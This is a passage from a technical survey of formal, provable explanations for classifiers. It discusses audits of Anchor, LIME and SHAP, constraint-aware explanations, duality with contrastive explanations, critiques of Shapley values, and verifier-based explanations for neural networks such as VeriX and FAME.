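The shares were as follows:

| Dataset (instances) | Anchor, optimistic | Anchor, pessimistic | Anchor, realistic | LIME, optimistic | LIME, pessimistic | LIME, realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult (5,579) | 80.5% | 1.6% | 17.9% | 61.3% | 7.9% | 30.8% |
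| lending (4,414) | 3.0% | 0.0% | 97.0% | 24.0% | 0.4% | 75.6% |
| recidivism (3,696) | 99.4% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 94.1% | 4.6% | 1.3% |
| compas (778) | 84.4% | 1.7% | 13.9% | 71.9% | 20.6% | 7.5% |
| german (1,000) | 99.7% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 85.3% | 14.6% | 0.1% |

Ignatiev and colleagues found the result for lending surprising, but the sizes of the explanations may account for it. On lending, the subset-minimal explanations that XPlainer derived from Anchor's rules had 1.4 features on average, so even a short rule had a good chance of being sufficient. These explanations averaged 6.0 features on recidivism and 9.0 on german, while Anchor's rules averaged 3.3 and 2.2.

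LIME had fewer optimistic explanations than Anchor on four datasets, but the audit does not show that LIME is more reliable. LIME requires the number of features to return as an input, and Ignatiev and colleagues set it to the size of a subset-minimal explanation that XPlainer had already computed, while Anchor ran without such help. LIME's output is also a set of weights, and its designers never claimed that the features with the largest weights were enough to guarantee the prediction.

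The test is also much stricter than Anchor's own standard. A single counterexample makes an explanation optimistic, whereas an anchor may have exceptions in up to 5% of sampled cases. The 99.4% for recidivism is the share of rules with at least one exception, not a measure of how common the exceptions are. Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues (2019) studied how common they are in *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, using a solver that estimates how many inputs support an Anchor explanation.

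Checking an explanation took 0.17 seconds or less on average on four datasets and 1.33 seconds on the german dataset. Subset-minimal repairs took under half a second on the same four datasets and 8.26 seconds on german. Finding a smallest explanation on german took 63 seconds. LIME and Anchor themselves took between 0.1 and 0.64 seconds. Ignatiev and colleagues considered XPlainer well suited to checking explainers on small and medium-sized models, but expected the hardness of the problem to limit its use on larger ones.

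### Counterexamples that cannot occur

The toad is a real animal from the dataset, but the solver may also return inputs that could never exist. The "adult" dataset, for example, records both a person's marital status and their relationship to the household, and the solver can combine "husband" with "never married" in a counterexample. An explanation may then look optimistic only because of impossible counterexamples. Abductive explanations are also affected, because they need extra features to exclude these impossible inputs.

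Gorji and Rubin (2021), in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, showed how to exclude such inputs. They take a formula κ that describes the possible inputs and a formula φ for the decision, and compute the prime implicants of "κ implies φ" instead of those of φ. An explanation then has to guarantee the decision only for possible inputs. They proved that every explanation computed without the constraint contains one computed with it, so adding the constraint never makes the shortest explanation longer. Using "κ and φ" instead would count impossible inputs as negative decisions and make the explanations as long as possible.

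They tried this on a decision tree that predicts outcomes after head injuries. The data divide patients into seven age groups, with a yes/no feature for each, and the constraint requires every patient to belong to exactly one group. Without the constraint, one patient's only explanation had four conditions: not in age group 6, not in age group 7, and specific results for movement and pupils. Adding the constraint also allowed an explanation with three conditions, because being in age group 1 rules out groups 6 and 7. The longer explanation remained valid and applies to more patients.

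Constraints can also increase the number of explanations. A tic-tac-toe position had 8 explanations without constraints, 11 once no square could hold both an X and an O, and 46 under the rule that the players take turns. Gorji and Rubin offer no general way to choose among them.

In these examples people wrote the constraints by hand. In *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022), Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues extracted them from the training data instead. Their program searches for if-then rules that always hold in the data, such as "if the relationship is husband, the status is married", and passes them to the solver along with the classifier. On "adult", adding the rules reduced the average size of the smallest explanations from 7.46 features to 3.65 for decision lists (ordered if-then rules) and from 5.02 to 2.84 for boosted trees. On "lending", where explanations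 for boosted trees were already short, the average only fell from 1.99 to 1.80.

Yu and colleagues also repeated the audit of heuristic explainers, and added SHAP, which scores features with a method from game theory. For boosted trees, averaged over 62 versions of 24 datasets, the share of correct explanations changed as follows:

| Explainer | Without constraints | With constraints |
|---|---|---|
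| LIME | 38.26% | 60.63% |
| SHAP | 72.89% | 93.75% |
| Anchor | 13.85% | 73.0% |

With the constraints in place, about two thirds of Anchor's failures disappeared, but more than a quarter of its explanations still failed. The 2019 audit used other models and fewer datasets, so one cannot correct its figures by the same proportion. Still, many of the explanations it judged optimistic may also have failed only on inputs that do not occur.

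The reliability of these numbers depends on the rules, and a rule can be false even if it has no exceptions in the training data. Yu and colleagues illustrate their method with a table of six people, in which the only man who is "not in family" is separated. From this they infer that all such men are separated, and they use this rule to drop marital status from the explanation of a low-income prediction. But a married man who lives apart from his family would match the shorter explanation, and the classifier would predict a high income for him.

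On the real datasets, the extracted rules were more than 99% accurate on average when Yu and colleagues tested them on new data. However, each dataset had about 2,000 rules, so a new input could easily break at least one, and the guarantee would not cover that input. Yu and colleagues suggest discarding rules that do badly on held-out data. They also provide an algorithm that lists the rules behind each explanation, so that a subject expert can reject an explanation that relies on a false rule.

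## How later work extended and narrowed the guarantee

### Contrastive explanations and duality

In late 2019, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva linked abductive explanations to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to change a classifier's prediction, in *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples*. They define an explanation as an irreducible set of feature values that guarantees a class, without reference to an instance. They use "counterexample" more broadly than for the single inputs that a solver returns, to mean an irreducible set of feature values that rules out the class.

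One of their examples is a set of rules for whether to wait for a table at a restaurant. There are two explanations for "wait":

- there are some patrons, and the estimated wait is not over 60 minutes;
- it is the weekend, the restaurant is not in the top price band, and the estimated wait is not over 60 minutes.

There are three counterexamples:

- the estimated wait is over 60 minutes;
- it is not the weekend, and the number of patrons is not "some";
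- the number of patrons is not "some", and the restaurant is in the top price band.

Each explanation contradicts each counterexample on at least one feature. Otherwise, an input could match both, and the classifier would have to give it two different predictions. One can therefore compute all the counterexamples from all the explanations, and vice versa. The counterexamples are the minimal consistent sets of values that contradict every explanation. Altering an input to match a counterexample changes a prediction of "wait". Raising the estimated wait above 60 minutes is enough, for example. Such a change may be large, while people who study adversarial examples usually look for changes too small to notice.

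Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues proved a similar result for single instances in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020). A contrastive explanation is an irreducible set of features that can alter the prediction if they change while the others stay fixed. The abductive explanations of a prediction are exactly the minimal hitting sets of its contrastive explanations, and vice versa. The proof is short because Raymond Reiter had established the same relation in the 1980s for the diagnosis of faulty systems.

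The admissions applicant with all four features has three abductive explanations, WG, WFE and FEG. The contrastive explanations are WF, WE, WG, FG and EG. WF is one because the classifier rejects an applicant who loses both W and F. It also shares a feature with each of WG, WFE and FEG, as the theorem requires. FE is the only pair that isn't a contrastive explanation, because an applicant who loses F and E still has W and G, which guarantee admission.

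This duality makes it possible to list all the explanations. Algorithm 2, which finds a smallest explanation, had collected four of the five contrastive explanations as conflicts by the time it returned WG. To find the remaining explanations, one adds the condition that a new candidate must not contain both W and G. The smallest remaining hitting set is EG, which fails the solver's test and yields the last conflict, WF. The next candidates, WFE and FEG, both pass. No other candidate satisfies the conditions, so the list is complete after three more solver calls.

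Ignatiev and colleagues presented their method as the first to enumerate abductive explanations. Shih and colleagues had already enumerated PI-explanations, but they had to compile the whole classifier first. The new method works with any solver that can answer entailment queries. However, a prediction may have too many explanations to list.

A contrastive explanation guarantees only that some change to its features will alter the prediction. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* adds the conditions under which a particular change is certain to work. Its example classifier outputs 1 if x3 is 1, or if x1 and x2 are both 1. The input (1, 0, 0) gets 0, and the contrastive explanations are {x2} and {x3}. Setting x3 to 1 always gives the output 1, but setting x2 to 1 is only certain to work if x1 stays at 1. The method finds such conditions by taking the altered input, here (1, 1, 0), and computing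 an abductive explanation of its new prediction, which is "x1 = 1 and x2 = 1". Any value in this explanation that differs from the original input (x2 = 1) is a change to make, and the rest (x1 = 1) are conditions to preserve. In tests on boosted trees and neural networks, these explanations generally needed no more changes than those of popular tools that return a single altered input.

### Which models are easy to explain

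In *Delivering Trustworthy AI through Formal XAI*, Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2022) admitted that the first experiments on formal explanations, including their own, "could hardly be considered encouraging". Some of the progress since then came from models that can be explained without a general solver.

In a monotone classifier, raising a feature's value never lowers the predicted class. The admissions classifier is monotone, so E and G guarantee admission exactly when an applicant with nothing else is admitted. For naive Bayes classifiers, monotone or not, a similar check adds up the free features' worst contributions to the log-odds. In a decision tree, the fixed values guarantee the prediction if they contradict every path that ends in a different class. All these checks take polynomial time, so Algorithm 1 is fast on all three kinds of classifier.

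*Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay* (2020) gives an algorithm that finds the first explanation, and each one after it, in polynomial time. In its tests, the older method, which compiles the classifier before explaining it, succeeded for only 9 of 37 classifiers within two hours and 32 gigabytes of memory.

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev report that, in trees built by state-of-the-art learners, often more than 80% of the paths contain a superfluous test. The 2020 duality paper contains an example, a textbook tree that predicts whether a user reads or skips a text. The tree tests the text's length, then whether the thread is new, and for follow-ups also whether the user knows the author. A short follow-up by a known author gets "reads" after all three tests, but the thread test is superfluous because a short text by a known author gets "reads" whether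 or not the thread is new. People can miss explanations even in a tree this small. For a short text in a new thread by a known author, Ignatiev and colleagues give "short and new thread" as the only abductive explanation, but "short and known author" is another.

*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) extends the easy cases to neural additive models, which apply a small separate network to each feature and add the results. One can therefore analyse the features separately and rank them, much as with naive Bayes. After this preparation, the number of solver queries needed to find a smallest explanation grows only logarithmically with the number of features.

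No such shortcut is known for general neural networks or for random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. The worst values for one tree may not be the worst for another, so a solver has to consider the trees together. Even so, Marques-Silva reports that formal explanations of random forests took less time to compute than heuristic ones. Formal explanations of general neural networks remain difficult to compute.

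### The dispute over Shapley values

Abductive explanations also gave researchers a standard for judging feature importance scores. SHAP bases its scores on Shapley values, which game theorists use to divide a payoff among players. SHAP starts from the model's average output over all inputs and fixes the features to the instance's values one by one. A feature's Shapley value is the change in the average output when that feature is fixed, averaged over all possible orders.

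*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) argues that these values can mislead, because they may assign more importance to a feature that is in no abductive explanation than to one that is. A model with two yes/no features shows how this can happen. It outputs 1 whenever x1 = 1, 4 for the input (0, 0), and 0 for the input (0, 1). For the input (1, 1), the only abductive explanation is "x1 = 1". If all four inputs are equally likely, the average output is 1.5. There are two orders:

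- Fixing x1 first lowers the average from 1.5 to 1, and fixing x2 then changes nothing.
- Fixing x2 first lowers the average from 1.5 to 0.5, and fixing x1 then raises it to 1.

The changes for x1 are −0.5 and +0.5, so its Shapley value is 0 even though x1 guarantees the output. The value for x2 is −0.5, so x2 gets all the importance.

Scoring the predicted class as 1 and every other class as 0 removes the disagreement in this example, but not in general. A defender of Shapley values can prefer this scoring because 0, 1 and 4 are only labels, so averaging them is questionable. It gives x1 a value of 0.5 and x2 a value of 0, which agrees with the abductive explanation. But the two methods can still disagree under this scoring. For example, if a classifier outputs 1 unless x1 = 0 and x2 = 1, then "x1 = 1" is again the only abductive explanation for the input (1, 1), yet x2 has a Shapley value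 of −1/8.

A better defense is that this number correctly measures average influence. Setting x2 to 1 does lower the average output from 0.75 to 0.5 when x1 is unknown. An abductive explanation instead shows what is enough to fix the prediction. A user who wants a guarantee should not rely on a ranking by Shapley values, but the examples do not prove that the values are wrong as averages or show how often the two methods disagree on real data. In their 2020 experiments, Ignatiev and colleagues found a strong correlation between contrastive explanations and SHAP's output.

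### Larger networks and smaller neighbourhoods

A distance-restricted explanation guarantees the prediction only while each feature outside the explanation stays within a distance ε of its value in the instance, whereas the original guarantee covers the full range of those features. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) develops the connection between distance-restricted explanations and robustness.

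The restriction allows researchers to use existing tools for verifying neural networks. Such a verifier takes an input and a distance ε, and tries to prove that no change within ε alters the prediction. To test whether a set of features is an explanation, one fixes the features in the set and lets the others change by up to ε. The set is an explanation if the verifier proves that the prediction stays the same, and is not one if the verifier finds an altered input with a different prediction.

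Distance-restricted explanations give a much weaker guarantee. With ε = 0.05 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, an explanation of a digit guarantees the prediction only if each omitted pixel changes by at most 0.05. Turning one of them from black to white could still change the prediction. If the network is robust to all changes within ε, the explanation is empty, and the reader learns nothing about why the network classified the image as a 7. A distance-restricted explanation therefore shows where small disturbances could matter, and its size depends on the ε that the user chose.

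*VeriX* (2022) introduced a tool that uses a verifier to test features one at a time. Its successor, VeriX+ (2024), starts with large batches of features and halves any batch that fails the test. It also orders the features by how much they can affect the network's output, because the order influences the result, as it did with the digits in 2018. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, compared the two search methods using the same verifier on a digit classifier with 20 ReLUs. Both methods found explanations of about 71 pixels, but testing one by one took 183 seconds and halving took 65.

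*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) aims to free many features at once without depending on a feature order. Checking each feature separately cannot justify this. In the admissions example, W can be freed because F, E and G guarantee admission, and G can be freed because W, F and E do, but freeing both leaves only F and E, which do not guarantee it. Separate checks do work for adding features to an explanation. If freeing one more feature, on top of those already free, produces a counterexample, that feature must stay fixed, and many features can be tested this way in parallel.

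FAME solves the problem with a batch certificate. It replaces the network with linear upper and lower bounds, which are quick to compute and always enclose the true outputs. For each rival class i, they give a number b_i, an upper limit on how far the rival's output exceeds the predicted class's output at the instance itself. They also give a number c_ij for each feature j, the most that this feature can add to the difference by moving within its range. The features in a set A can all vary together if

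b_i + (sum of c_ij over all j in A) ≤ 0 for every rival class i.

Each rival class thus has a limit of −b_i, and freeing a feature adds an amount to each class's total. In an example by Boumazouza and colleagues, the limits for two rival classes are 10 and 20. Freeing the first of three features adds 2 and 8 to the totals, the second adds 7 and 4, and the third adds 3 and 3. FAME always frees the feature whose largest addition, as a share of the limit, is smallest. It frees the third feature (30% at most) and then the first (40%), which brings the totals to 5 and 11. Freeing the second as well would bring the first total to 12, above the limit of 10, so that feature stays fixed.

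The bounds get looser as more features move, so FAME initially assumes that only a limited number of features change at once. After it frees a batch, it recomputes the bounds and looks for another, and finally tests the remaining features singly. The result is a valid explanation, but it may contain features that are there only because the bounds were too loose. To remove them, Boumazouza and colleagues can run VeriX+ on what is left. They compared the methods on networks for handwritten digits (ε = 0.05) and traffic signs (ε = 0.01), with these average sizes and times:

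| Network | VeriX+ | FAME | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 features, 13.9 s | 225 features, 8.8 s | 224 features, 13.7 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 features, 56.7 s | 122 features, 5.6 s | 114 features, 33.8 s |
| Signs, fully connected | 313 features, 56.2 s | 333 features, 5.3 s | 333 features, 9.3 s |
| Signs, convolutional | 338 features, 185.0 s | 322 features, 7.4 s | 322 features, 138.1 s |

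FAME's explanations were larger on the fully connected network for signs, although Boumazouza and colleagues write that it consistently produces smaller ones. Their 25-fold speed-up on the last network applies to FAME without the final check. With the check, the whole process was only about a quarter faster than VeriX+ alone. On every network, the check removed fewer than nine features per explanation on average, so the loose bounds did little harm here. The networks were small, and the fully connected ones had just 20 hidden units.

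The larger test was a ResNet, a network with connections that skip layers, trained on the small colour photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset. VeriX+ ran out of time or memory on it. With an ε of 2/255, a single round of FAME freed an average of 5.5 of the 1,024 pixels, while repeated rounds freed 476 and took 32 minutes per image. The full procedure adds a step that can only free more pixels, yet Boumazouza and colleagues report a lower average for it, 241, and do not explain why. Depending on which of these last two averages is used, the explanations still contained roughly half to three quarters of the image, and nobody knows how many of those pixels are necessary.

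On large networks, verifiers often reach their time limit without deciding whether a feature is needed. Earlier methods then keep the feature in the explanation and don't distinguish it from those the prediction demonstrably needs. De Palma and colleagues separate the two groups and let the undecided features vary in later tests, which gives the verifier more room to find counterexamples.

They tested this on a convolutional network for digits with about 230,000 ReLUs and ε = 0.25. For the first three test images, the usual method took about four hours per image and returned 452 pixels on average, all of them undecided. The new method took 74 minutes and returned 457 pixels, with counterexamples for 207 of them. The explanation is no shorter, but those 207 pixels give the reader a smaller group to look at first. A counterexample in this method may depend on changes to undecided features,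 so it does not prove that the pixel would be needed if those stayed fixed. In one of their examples, this led the new method to keep a feature that the usual method had dropped. For smaller networks, their algorithm also reuses work from earlier queries, which made it up to 16 times faster than previous search methods.

### Ranges in place of exact values

Exact values make an explanation narrower than it needs to be, as in the earlier example with two integers, and real-valued features make this worse. Suppose a bank approves a loan if income plus savings is at least 50,000, and an applicant has an income of 40,000 and savings of 30,000. Neither value guarantees approval alone, because the other could be zero, so the abductive explanation is "income is 40,000 and savings are 30,000", which covers only people with exactly these figures.

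*Delivering Inflated Explanations* (2023) replaces each exact value in an explanation with a set of values that still guarantees the prediction. Widening the range for income first gives "income is at least 20 and savings are at least 30", while starting with savings gives "income is at least 40 and savings are at least 10". Both cover many more applicants than the original explanation, but the result again depends on the order. Inflation does not change which features belong to an explanation, so the duality with contrastive explanations still holds. Chunxi Ji and Adnan Darwiche proposed a related form, called general reasons, for features with more than two values.

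Separate ranges cannot express the bank's rule, which allows a higher income to make up for lower savings. Labbaf and colleagues (2025) go beyond ranges with "space explanations". *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* notes that these use Craig interpolants to generalize abductive explanations. When two formulas contradict each other, a Craig interpolant is a third formula that follows from the first, contradicts the second and uses only the variables they share. Here the first formula describes the applicant, and the second states that the model gives a different prediction. They share only the input features, so the interpolant describes a region around the applicant in which the prediction cannot change. For the loan, "income plus savings is at least 50" is such a region, and it covers every applicant the bank would approve. For a neural network, the formula may be long, which can make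 it harder to read than a list of ranges.
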